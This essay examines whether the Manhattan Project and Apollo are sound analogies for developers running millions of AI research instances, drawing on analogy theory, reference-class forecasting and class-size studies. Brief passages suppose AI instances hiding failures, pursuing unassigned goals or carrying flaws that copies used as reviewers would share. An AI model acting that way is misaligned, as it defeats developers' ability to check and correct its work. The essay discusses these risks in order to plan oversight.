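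The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981) that surface details can influence which policy people recommend. Students read about an invented crisis in which a hostile neighbour threatened a small country. Some versions included reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars, while others included reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended stronger intervention, although these details had no bearing on what the United States should do.

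Listing differences does not protect against a misleading comparison if the writer has already chosen a side. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo comparing the American position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954. He found few likenesses and many differences. For example, France had fought to keep a colony, and its war was unpopular at home, while Johnson had just won an election with overwhelming support. The New York Review of Books objects that 1954 was the year of France's defeat. A comparison with 1950 or 1951, before France had committed half a million men, would have shown France in much the same position as the United States. Bundy might also have asked whether the United States would resemble the France of 1954 after three more years of war.

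The Manhattan Project and Apollo also come to mind easily, because they were large, famous and successful. A failed programme of the same size would be as informative about what an organisation can do with a huge workforce, but few people would think of it.

### Published comparisons with AI

Writers have already compared AI with both programmes, usually to recommend or oppose a policy. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) responded to calls for a crash programme to build AI. It warned that people who draw comparisons with famous projects borrow the authority of a past success. Its five differences concern building AGI, so an analyst has to re-examine each one before using it against the surge argument.

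Two of the differences also apply to automated AI research. The Manhattan Project drew on about fifty years of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, so AI instances trying to improve AI models work without an equally settled theory. The Manhattan Project also had a clear goal. Everyone involved knew they had succeeded after the first test explosion, but researchers do not agree on how to recognise AGI. Martin and Halina accept that success is usually easier to define for a narrow AI system, such as one that plays chess. Similarly, a developer can give an instance a definite task, such as reducing the cost of a training run, even if the larger goal is vague.

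Another difference is how easily experts can be brought together, and it reverses when the workers are AI instances. Many of the best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to gather them on one project. Martin and Halina point out that AI experts, by contrast, work for competing companies. But a developer that has trained a capable model can run as many copies as its hardware allows and direct them all to one goal.

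The last two differences have less force. Martin and Halina calculated that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2019 dollars and found no AI initiative near that level. AI spending has since grown enormously, and Chessen and Martell wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that training a leading model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Martin and Halina's final difference is that fear of a German bomb made researchers work with urgency. An AI instance does not need that motivation to work long hours, although urgency may still affect the people who fund and direct it.

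Chessen and Martell responded to the advisory commission that had urged Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI. They prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and civilian and spread its benefits widely. They argue that a secret military programme would concentrate power, lose public trust and encourage a race with China. They expect AGI to be useful across the economy, so they want a national programme to fund safety research, data and energy as well as better models, and to help people adopt AGI.

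Their argument is about how a government should organise AI development, not how many workers it can use. Still, it shows that the surge argument's two source cases were quite different from each other. Only one of the two programmes was secret, which is a problem for anyone who lists "secrecy" as a feature of past research surges.

### Applying the procedure to the surge argument

Suppose an AI developer has to decide whether to plan its research around millions of instances. The known facts are that a developer can run many copies of one model, that Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at once, and that people still direct those agents. It is unclear how much of the agents' work is usable and how many instances future hardware will support. The developer would be presuming that research output keeps rising with the number of instances, that it can check all the work, and that the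 instances will do what it asks.

The following table compares the two past programmes with AI research. The last column gives the status of the AI side of each comparison.

| Feature | Manhattan Project and Apollo | AI research instances | Alike? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | A working bomb; a Moon landing | Better models, with no agreed end point | No | Known |
| Prior science | Basic principles established | No settled theory of intelligence | No | Known |
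| Make-up of the workforce | Mostly builders, operators and other support staff | Copies of a few models, all on research tasks | No | Known |
| Physical plant | Factories, reactors and launch sites | Data centres and power supply | Yes | Known |
| Funding | Government, about 0.4% of GDP a year each | Mostly companies that expect a profit | Partly | Known |
| Copying | Each worker hired and trained separately | One trained model, copied to any free chips | No | Known |
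| Checking of output | Inspection, then tests of the whole system | Automatic tests for some work, human review for the rest | Partly | Unclear |
| Trust in workers | Vetting, which missed some spies | Goals that developers cannot fully verify | No | Presumed |

The procedure includes no way to weigh these rows against each other, which would require knowledge of causes. But each row can be matched to a claim in the surge argument. Copying supports the claim about speed, and physical plant limits it. The goal and the prior science matter mainly for yield, since both affect how easily a developer can divide the work.

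A rocket launch tests whether thousands of people's work fits together, but NASA also employed its own engineers to monitor contractors throughout. AI developers can test code automatically, but choosing a promising experiment or interpreting a surprising result still takes judgement. Human review has already been a bottleneck at Anthropic. This row will matter much less if AI instances can do most of the checking, but it is unclear whether they can.

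The table lists trust as presumed because the surge argument works only if the instances pursue the goals they are given. Human workers can also be disloyal, as the Soviet spies who passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project were. But each spy was one person among more than a hundred thousand and had access to only part of the work, whereas a hidden flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, including any the developer uses to check the others.

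The Goldberg rule adds the order of events, which the table leaves out. In both programmes, most of the workforce arrived after researchers had settled the basic science, to build and run plants or to make equipment. In the surge argument, by contrast, the millions of workers do research, the part of past programmes that needed the fewest people. AI agents still work much like those earlier workforces, carrying out well-defined tasks while people set the priorities.

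A timeline also helps avoid Bundy's mistake of comparing the present with only one moment in the past. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are equal to about 7% of the 411,000 people in the American space programme in 1965, but about 64% of the 46,700 in 1960. An analyst who compares AI developers with NASA in 1960 should ask what let NASA absorb so many people over the next five years, and whether AI developers have an equivalent.

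Alexander's question helps a developer identify evidence that would overturn each presumption. If the developer runs ten times as many instances on the same goal, with the same computing power for experiments, and finished research hardly increases, it should stop presuming that output rises with the number of instances. If the share of faulty work that gets past review climbs as instances are added, the developer can no longer assume that its checks will keep up. An audit showing that instances hide failures or pursue unassigned goals would overturn the presumption of trust. Neustadt and Fineberg add that people should decide in advance what they would do instead. A developer might move money from additional instances to experiments in the first case, keep the number of instances steady in the second, and withdraw the model from unsupervised work in the third.

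The swine flu case suggests separating decisions that have different deadlines. A developer may have to order chips and power years ahead, much as the government had to order vaccine early. The developer can decide much later whether to hand research to millions of AI instances, and can make that step depend on results with fewer instances.

### Which entries count

The main objection to this method is that it has no rule for deciding which entries count, so someone who picks the entries can make almost any two cases look alike or unlike. Bundy produced a respectable list of differences in support of a policy that failed. All five of Martin and Halina's differences were reasonable in 2019, but one of them supports the surge argument once the workers are AI instances.

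Counting the entries does not help, because their number depends on how the analyst divides them. The "Copying" row in the table could be split into hiring time, training cost and housing, which would add two differences but no evidence. May's advice to find three likenesses and three differences is useful for slowing people down, but nearly any two cases would have three of each.

One reply is that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical weapon, while AI is general-purpose software developed by private companies.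 Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the works also use nuclear history to supply concepts, warn of mistakes and widen the range of policies people will consider.

Hatz selected works that already drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but it does not test whether their recommendations are right or how well each use of the analogy works for research surges.

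Concepts transfer most easily. In Hatz's example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. They proposed that rival states could deter one another from seeking dominance if each could sabotage the others' AI projects. Past research surges offer more modest concepts, such as the difference between peak staff and total hires, or between the people who do the work and those who monitor it. These help an analyst ask better questions about AI labour, even if AI instances turn out to behave nothing like human workers.

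A historical comparison can be useful as a warning even when the two cases differ, but it doesn't justify every response. In a work included in Hatz's review, Ord describes how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. This lesson holds as long as secrets can leak from an AI company too. But the memory of 1918 was also a warning, and it led the government to vaccinate tens of millions of people against a pandemic that never came. A loose comparison is enough to justify a small precaution, such as asking whether reviewers can keep up with AI instances, but a large response needs evidence that the cause of the earlier failure is present again. History News Network recommends using comparisons with 1918 to find holes in existing beliefs, and past research surges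 can be used the same way.

Historical cases can also suggest more options. In the years after 1944, political leaders seriously discussed placing nuclear technology under international control, and some researchers now cite those discussions when they propose equally ambitious arrangements for AI. Apollo supports the possibility claim and also gives AI developers a method to try, which is to assign most of the work to others and keep enough experts of their own to monitor them.

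None of these uses supports the claims about speed and yield, because both claims are predictions. *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience* (Inboden, 2013) treats prediction as only one of several ways policymakers use history. Prediction is also the use that depends most on a close likeness. An AI developer could copy NASA's way of monitoring contractors and still have no reason to expect a million instances to produce more research than a hundred thousand.

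## Deciding which differences matter by tracing causes

To decide which differences matter, an analyst can ask what each feature did in the source case. A difference matters if it removes or changes something that helped cause the result. Otherwise the analyst can ignore it, however striking it looks. Philosophers of science have worked out how to trace causes for this purpose. American attempts to reduce school class sizes show what can go wrong when people try to reproduce a result in a new setting without the conditions that produced it.

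### What an analogy has to state

Hesse's table separates the similarities between two cases from the causes at work within each. She also held that an analogy fails if the target turns out to lack a property or causal relation that is essential in the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of heat conduction, a theory physicists developed by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. The amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, so Hesse's rule made the comparison unacceptable once physicists discovered that the amount of heat does not. The encyclopedia calls the rule too strict, because a property that is essential for one conclusion may be irrelevant to another.

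According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, the philosopher Paul Bartha thought Hesse's theory still relied too heavily on similarities between the cases. Bartha's model, published in 2010, starts from the links within each case and has two conditions.

- Prior association: the person making the argument must state a clear connection, in the source case, between the features that both cases share and the further feature in the conclusion.
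- Potential for generalisation: there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests by analogy that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To test the analogy, Bartha would write out the proof about rectangles, list every assumption it uses, and check whether any of them lacks a counterpart in three dimensions. Features that the proof never uses do not matter, however many of them rectangles and boxes share. The analogy is therefore only as strong as the stated link between the shared features and the conclusion.

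A similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy if the shared feature hinders the outcome. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could also exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today. Size may have the same effect in the surge argument. The Manhattan Project and a workforce of a million AI instances are both huge. If size made the Manhattan Project harder to run, the project succeeded in spite of its size, and the similarity is a reason for caution.

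The surge argument as it stands does not meet Bartha's first condition. Its third premise is that AI instances resemble past workers in the respects that matter, but it does not specify them. An analyst could, for example, complete the premise by claiming that extra workers helped past programmes because managers had divided the work into tasks that new people could learn, and could tell whether a task had been done properly. The analyst could then check that claim against the history and look for the same conditions in AI research.

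### Support factors and smaller school classes

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has studied why policies that succeed in one place fail in another. Joyce and Cartwright's *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* distinguishes the claim "It worked" from "It will work here". A good experiment supports only the claim that a programme worked for the people in the study. To predict that it will work somewhere else, an analyst needs three kinds of information about the new place.

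- Structure: whether local conditions allow the causal chain at all. Rewarding parents will not get more children vaccinated if there is no clinic within reach and the local culture strongly opposes vaccination.
- Support factors: what must be present for the cause to have its usual effect. Educational software, for example, may need pupils who can use a computer.
- Derailers: what could interrupt the chain. A programme with a lot of homework may fail where many pupils spend hours travelling to school.

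The best-known experiment on class size is Project STAR, which ran in Tennessee from 1985 to 1989. In each of 79 schools, researchers randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers to a small class of 13 to 17 pupils, a regular class of 22 to 25, or a regular class with a teacher's aide. The small classes continued until the end of third grade. Von Hippel and Wagner, in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*, report that small classes raised reading and mathematics scores by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 56th and 58th. Poor children and African Americans gained more. The aides had no effect, so the benefit did not come simply from adding an adult to the room.

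In July 1996, California passed a law to shrink classes across the state. Its elementary classes averaged 29 pupils, the most in the country. The state offered school districts $650 for each pupil from kindergarten to third grade in a class of 20 or fewer, at a cost of about $1 billion in the first year. *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), the final report of the official evaluation, reports that the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46% within three years, from 62,226 to 91,112. The proportion without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5% by the programme's second year, and most of these teachers went to schools with the most disadvantaged pupils. Schools also ran short of rooms and took space from special education, music, athletics and childcare.

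Test scores in California rose during these years, but the evaluators could not show that smaller classes were responsible. In 1998, third-graders in small classes scored slightly higher than those in large ones. Later groups of pupils had spent more years in small classes, but their gains did not match the extra exposure. By 2001 almost every class was small, so there was no comparison group. Bohrnstedt and Stecher could not tell whether the effect was weak or their design could not detect it.

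The size of the reduction does not easily explain the disappointing result. Before STAR, the education researcher Gene Glass had summarised earlier experiments with a formula:

expected gain = β × ln(pupils in a large class ÷ pupils in a small class)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Glass estimated β at 0.45 from five randomised studies that lasted more than a semester. The formula predicts a gain of 0.18 standard deviations for a cut from 22.5 pupils to 15, close to what STAR found, and 0.17 for California's cut from 29 to 20. Five studies are a small basis for a formula, and von Hippel and Wagner regard California's reduction as less deep than STAR's. Even so, someone who applied the formula in 1996 would have expected California to achieve most of STAR's gain.

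Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, found that smaller classes raised scores in California, but that the growing share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification reduced the benefit. According to von Hippel and Wagner, the study found that smaller classes alone added 0.1 standard deviations and that the influx of underqualified teachers cancelled the gain. In their own summary, Jepsen and Rivkin say only that the benefit was dampened. Class Size Matters (2015), an advocacy group, quotes their finding of "little or no support" for a lasting fall in the quality of teaching. These accounts are consistent if the shortage of qualified teachers did most harm in the early years and eased as new teachers gained experience.

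Qualified teachers and spare classrooms were support factors for smaller classes. This was hard to see from the STAR experiment, because its 79 schools needed few extra teachers and could hire them as usual. In California, the programme itself caused the shortage. A table comparing the two states in 1995 would have listed qualified teachers as a similarity, since almost all of California's teachers had full credentials at the time. An analyst therefore has to ask whether a support factor is present in the target and whether enough of it will remain once the programme reaches full size.

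A lack of support factors does not explain every failure. Florida limited its youngest classes to 18 pupils after a vote in 2002, and its test scores did not improve either, but inexperienced teachers do not seem to have been the reason. In 1989 Tennessee began giving its 17 poorest districts money to reduce their classes to 15 pupils, but von Hippel and Wagner found no evidence that scores rose. The districts apparently did not hire the teachers they needed, so their classes may never have shrunk. Similarly, a developer's budget for AI instances does not show how many of them do useful research.

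Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple equation for the influence of a support factor. The effect of one more unit of the cause is

b + g × W

where b is the effect without the support factor, W is how much of the support factor is present, and g is how strongly it changes the effect. Suppose that W is the share of AI agents' work that somebody checks, and that each agent produces 0.1 + 0.9 × W useful results a week. These values are invented. If reviewers check everything, 1,000 agents produce 1,000 useful results. If the developer then runs 10,000 agents with the same reviewers, W falls to 0.1 and the total is 1,900. The developer has ten times the agents but less than twice the output.

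An analyst who corrects only for the amount of the support factor assumes that g is the same in both cases. Khosrowi's example is extra tuition, which may help pupils in one population but hurt them in another, where classmates stigmatise those who need it. With AI, extra reviewers help less if they are copies of the model that did the work, because they may miss the same errors. The developer could then have plenty of review and still miss many errors.

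### Steel's method and the extrapolator's circle

Checking whether the causes and support factors are present in the target leads to a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Suppose researchers have learned from a source case that X causes Y through Z. To justify the same conclusion about the target, they could show that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But that would already establish that X causes Y in the target, so they would not need the source case.

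The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way out in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His method, comparative process tracing, has three steps:

1. Work out the causal chain in the source case by looking for the distinctive marks that each stage would leave.
2. Identify the stages where the target is most likely to differ.
3. Compare the source and target at those stages, choosing late ones through which any effect has to pass.

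Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several animal species, though to very different degrees. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Scientists wanted to know whether the human body processes the poison as those animals do. In a simplified version of the causal chain, exposure leads through stages X, A, Z, B and E to cancer, and the species are most likely to differ at Z and E. Anything at Z that blocked the effect would also show up at E, the last stage, so scientists need to compare humans with the animals only at E.

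Some philosophers, including Julian Reiss, doubt that this escapes the circle. Steel's method is also designed to show only that a cause has an effect in the target. Khosrowi (2021), in *What’s (Successful) Extrapolation?*, distinguishes this from showing that the effect will be similar or how large it will be. Estimating the size of an effect generally requires stronger assumptions. Steel's method could therefore support the claim that extra AI instances contribute something to research, but it could not show how output grows with their number, as the yield claim requires.

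Khosrowi's main objection is that the method helps little with predictions about policies nobody has tried. In the aflatoxin case, people had already swallowed the poison and some had developed cancer, so scientists were explaining an effect that had occurred. They could also experiment on human cells. Officials usually want to predict the effect of something new. For example, free insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Where nobody has received a net, no statistics can show what share of people would hang one. Officials could hand out nets to find out, but then they would learn the effect directly and would not need the earlier study.

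Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the chain separately. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents or local experts what people would do with free nets. The people interviewed may overestimate how faithfully they would follow instructions, or may have a reason to mislead. At best, interviews can show whether a stage is likely to work, not how strong its effect will be.

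AI research lies between these cases. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott argues that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. Developers can observe the causal chain among the agents they already run, but not yet among a million. Data from the smaller workforce will help only if the same causes still determine the result in a far larger one, and a programme's own growth can change those causes, as it did in California. Developers do have one advantage over officials handing out bed nets, because they can run copies of the same worker repeatedly under different conditions.

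### How workers led to enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Oak Ridge had to separate the two. They are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by just over 1%, so every practical method had to use the difference in mass.

In late 1942 the project's leaders did not know which method would work on an industrial scale, so they built two large plants at the same time. At Y-12, machines called calutrons used magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more sharply. At K-25, pumps forced a uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly faster. In 1944 the leaders added S-50, which used heat to separate uranium in liquid form. In the spring of 1945 they began running the plants in series. S-50 enriched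 the uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 completed the enrichment. The product went to Los Alamos for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

Labour's clearest contribution was building and running these plants. Y-12 alone employed about 22,000 people at its peak. Many of the calutron operators were young women recently out of high school, who watched meters and adjusted dials without knowing what the machines produced. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project's district headquarters, later recalled that they outproduced a team of scientists in a contest. The operators did this well after brief training because scientists and engineers had already worked out what the dials should control and what a good reading looked like.

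More workers could not have removed several of the other obstacles. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. In late 1943 the first set of magnets short-circuited and had to go back to the manufacturer. At K-25, researchers struggled to make a barrier that had fine enough holes and could withstand the corrosive gas. Construction of the building went ahead, but extra builders would probably not have enabled the plant to produce uranium any sooner.

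The S-50 plant shows how output could rise without more people at the final stage. It raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7% to between 0.85% and 0.9%, so a calutron processing the same amount of material handled roughly a fifth to a quarter more uranium-235 with the same operator. The improvement came from a rival separation method and the decision to combine it with the others.

The table separates these contributions. Its last column contains judgements about what would have happened with a different workforce, since nobody can rerun the project.

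| Link in the chain | What it depended on most | Would more workers alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ways to separate uranium | Earlier physics and laboratory research | A little, by testing more designs at once |
| Obtaining equipment and materials | Money, government priority and skilled manufacturers | Partly |
| Building the plants | Construction labour | Yes, once designs and parts were ready |
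| Running the plants | Trained operators and reliable machines | Yes, until every machine had a full crew |
| Reaching bomb-grade uranium | Combining three methods in series | Only by speeding up earlier links |

Oak Ridge therefore supports the conclusion that an organisation can use many new workers once researchers have turned a scientific problem into repeatable jobs. The surge argument depends on a broader claim. The project had enough money to pursue several methods at once, and AI developers could likewise assign instances to rival ideas. But pursuing thousands of ideas is very different from pursuing three methods, all of which proved useful at Oak Ridge.

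### Three links to test in AI systems

A developer who follows Steel can concentrate on the stages where AI research is most likely to differ from Oak Ridge. Because a developer can copy a trained model, hiring and training are not the main concern. The surge argument depends on what happens between starting an instance and improving a model. The instances need separate tasks, somebody has to check their work, and the results have to combine into a better model. The instances also need computing power for experiments, which has a role similar to that of the plants at Oak Ridge.

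Dividing the work was easy at Y-12 because every calutron needed an operator, and each new operator could do the same job as the last. In research, repeating someone else's experiment is a useful check but seldom produces a new finding. A developer could test how well research divides among agents by choosing several research goals of similar difficulty and randomly assigning 100, 1,000 or 10,000 agents to each. It should count distinct findings that hold up, not completed tasks. If the largest groups complete many more tasks but produce few additional findings, the developer has run out of ways to divide the work.

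Checking was also easier at Oak Ridge, where operators could read their meters and chemists could measure how enriched each batch was. A research result may look convincing and still be wrong. To test this link, a developer could plant known errors in a sample of agents' work, give its reviewers ten times their usual load, and record how many errors they miss. It could repeat the test with AI reviewers, including some from a different model family, to find out whether copies of the same model overlook the same mistakes. Like testing insecticide on local mosquitoes, this would test one stage without running the whole programme.

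The load in such a test has to match what the full workforce would create. A pilot with a few hundred extra agents could rely on reviewers with spare time, much as STAR could rely on the ordinary supply of teachers, so even a perfect result might be little guide to how a million agents would perform. The developer should set the number of reviewers per agent at the level it expects to have at full scale, even if it could provide more for the pilot.

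The last causal link is from checked findings to better models. Every gram of enriched uranium at Oak Ridge added to the supply, but research findings can overlap. If two methods each cut the cost of training by 10%, together they should cut it by 19%, unless both remove the same waste. A developer could apply random selections of accepted findings to small training runs and compare the combined gain with the gain from each finding alone. If the overlaps were large, counting findings would overstate progress. The test would use scarce computing power, and because some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, the developer would still have to confirm the most important combinations at full size.

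## Choosing a reference class

Tracing causes requires detailed knowledge of a past programme and doesn't show how often such programmes succeed. A forecaster taking the outside view starts with that frequency, then considers the details of the new case. The main difficulty is deciding which past cases are similar enough to belong in the reference class. AI research instances could be grouped with the Manhattan Project, all government crash programmes, a whole country's researchers, or earlier machines that took over research tasks.

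### The outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls persuading Israeli education officials in the 1970s that high schools needed a course on judgement and decision making, and assembling a team to write the textbook. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

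He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

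Minutes before he gave this answer, Fox had written down an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the team's approach the inside view. The members had extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were easier than the rest, and had not allowed for the illnesses, divorces and trouble with bureaucracies that later delayed them.

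Kahneman thinks Fox's forecast came close to the result by luck, and he does not count it as evidence for the method. He thinks a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and a forecaster can adjust from there. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his high school basketball team. Similarly, forecasters can start from past research surges and adjust for what they know about AI.

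### Flyvbjerg's procedure and Hong Kong's roads

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure that governments now use. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Collect the outcomes and work out how often each size of outcome occurred.
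3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, applied these steps to the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million. They defined cost overrun as the actual cost minus the estimate, divided by the estimate, after removing inflation. They left out projects that began before 1993, when the government changed how it estimated costs. This left 18 projects with usable figures for the earliest estimate.

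About half of these projects overran that estimate by more than 13%, and about a fifth by more than 44%. A government willing to accept a 50% chance of an overrun should therefore add 13% to a new estimate, and one that will accept only a 20% chance should add 44%. For a road estimated at HK$200 million, those budgets would be HK$226 million and HK$288 million.

To test the result, Flyvbjerg and colleagues removed one project at a time, recalculated the percentages from the other 17, and checked whether the larger budget would have covered the removed project. The allowance meant to be enough half the time covered 9 of the 18 projects, and the one meant to be enough 80% of the time covered 14, or 78%. This shows the figures describe the old projects consistently, but new roads could still turn out differently.

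Some evidence suggests that outside information improves forecasts more generally. Flyvbjerg describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. The average expectation was 20% lower in another group, who first had to state their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Evidence from real projects is weaker. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote a British transport official who said that costs now stay under control and the allowances have become too generous, but this is one official's opinion, reported by people who developed or commissioned such forecasts.

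The procedure appeals to people who distrust forecasts from interested parties. Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts partly on honest optimism and partly on promoters who deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding. A forecast based on past outcomes avoids both problems, as long as the promoters do not choose the reference class. AI companies that raise money on the promise of automated research have similar reasons to be optimistic.

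Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss an unprecedented extreme outcome, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both limits apply to research by millions of AI instances. However, the novelty of AI alone does not justify ignoring the past. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo observed in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat every problem as unique and neglect the statistics of earlier ones.

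### The reference class problem

Even a road can belong to several reference classes. Using 172 completed road projects, Flyvbjerg calculated for Britain's Department for Transport that a road's estimated cost should be raised by 15% for an even chance of an overrun, or by 32% for a 20% chance. Hong Kong's figure for a 20% chance is much higher, at 44%. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the British percentages apply to estimates made when the government decides to build, much later than the Hong Kong estimates. But a planner who wanted a smaller budget could still argue that a new road in Hong Kong belonged with the British ones.

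The logician John Venn raised the general problem in 1866. Any person or event has many properties, so it belongs to many classes, and the outcome of interest may be common in one class and rare in another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class is contained in another, as when a forecaster narrows the class from all drivers to drivers under 25.

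Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle cases where two classes only overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses an example from philosophy about a rodeo that many people attended without paying. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian Boy Scout, and nobody has data on people who are both. The chance that he paid is 90% if he counts as a Boy Scout and 67% if he counts as a Canadian. Neither class falls within the other, so neither is narrower in Reichenbach's sense.

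Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that it is often possible to reach a reasonable and informative conclusion even without data on the overlap. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling the 90% a degree of belief.

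### Narrow classes and broad ones

Narrowing a reference class makes its cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. The forum post *Multitudinous outside views* illustrates this with the question of how long Kim Jong Un will live. A forecaster could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy the post gives as 68, but Kim's position makes him unlike most of them. Dictators are a closer match. Dictators of small nuclear states who remember what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme are closer still, but Kim is the only member of that class.

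A simple formula shows what a forecaster gains and loses by choosing a broader class:

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of cases in the class, p is the frequency of success in it, and bias is the difference between that frequency and the true chance for the new case. Suppose the true chance is 60%. A perfectly relevant class of five cases has no bias, but its typical error from chance is about 22 percentage points. A broader class of 100 cases with a success rate of 45% has a bias of 15 points, but chance adds little to that, so its typical error is about 16 points. The broader class gives the better forecast, even though its cases are less similar to the new one.

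If the broad class had a success rate of 35%, its typical error would be about 25 points, and the five relevant cases would be the better choice. In practice, the forecaster does not know how biased the broad class is. Estimating the bias would require many closely relevant cases, which would make the broad class unnecessary.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a hydroelectric dam in Canada, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum to get started. Governments have built thousands of roads and dams, so a forecaster can usually reach that number and still include only similar projects, whereas the argument from historical research surges starts with two cases.

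### Why many predictions are easier than one

Roth and Tolbert distinguish predicting one event from predicting thousands of events of the same kind. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of returning within 12 weeks. Both are correct on average for every class of patient that anybody has checked, such as men, women and people over 65, but they often disagree about individual patients. This looks like the reference class problem repeated for every patient.

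The hospital can use the disagreements to improve the models. It takes the patients for whom the models differ substantially and groups them by which model gives the higher chance of return. Suppose that in one group A predicts an average return rate of 30% and B predicts 10%, so at least one of them must be wrong. If 26% of the group return, B is off by 16 points, and the hospital can correct B's predictions for that group.

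Each such correction reduces a model's average squared error. This error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the two models must agree about nearly every patient. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1 and end within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. This takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records.

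This does not help with Alfred, because he either paid or did not, and one result can't show whether 90% or 67% was the better estimate. The same is true of a forecast that one developer will succeed in using a million AI instances. If one forecaster puts the chance at 90% and another at 50%, success would somewhat favor the first forecast but be compatible with both.

A developer can still break parts of the question into many smaller predictions, such as whether researchers will keep the result of each task it gives an agent. After thousands of these forecasts, it could soon see which of two rival forecasting models was wrong about which kinds of task. This would improve estimates of how much of today's agents' work is usable, though that share might fall if a much larger workforce ran out of good tasks or reviewers.

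### Crash programmes that succeeded and failed

The most obvious class for the surge argument contains famous crash programmes. Levin and Maas's five examples, the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics facilities, all succeeded. That does not make success certain for the next one. A common correction for small samples adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

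estimated chance = (successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1)

Five successes in five cases give 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 92%.

Governments have also launched many ambitious technical programmes that failed, or that achieved much less than their supporters had promised.

| Programme | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | Cancelled after about $1 billion; no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power |
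| Soviet crewed Moon landing | 1964–1974 | Abandoned after all four test launches of its giant N1 rocket failed |
| American "war on cancer" | From 1971 | No general cure, but better treatments over several decades |
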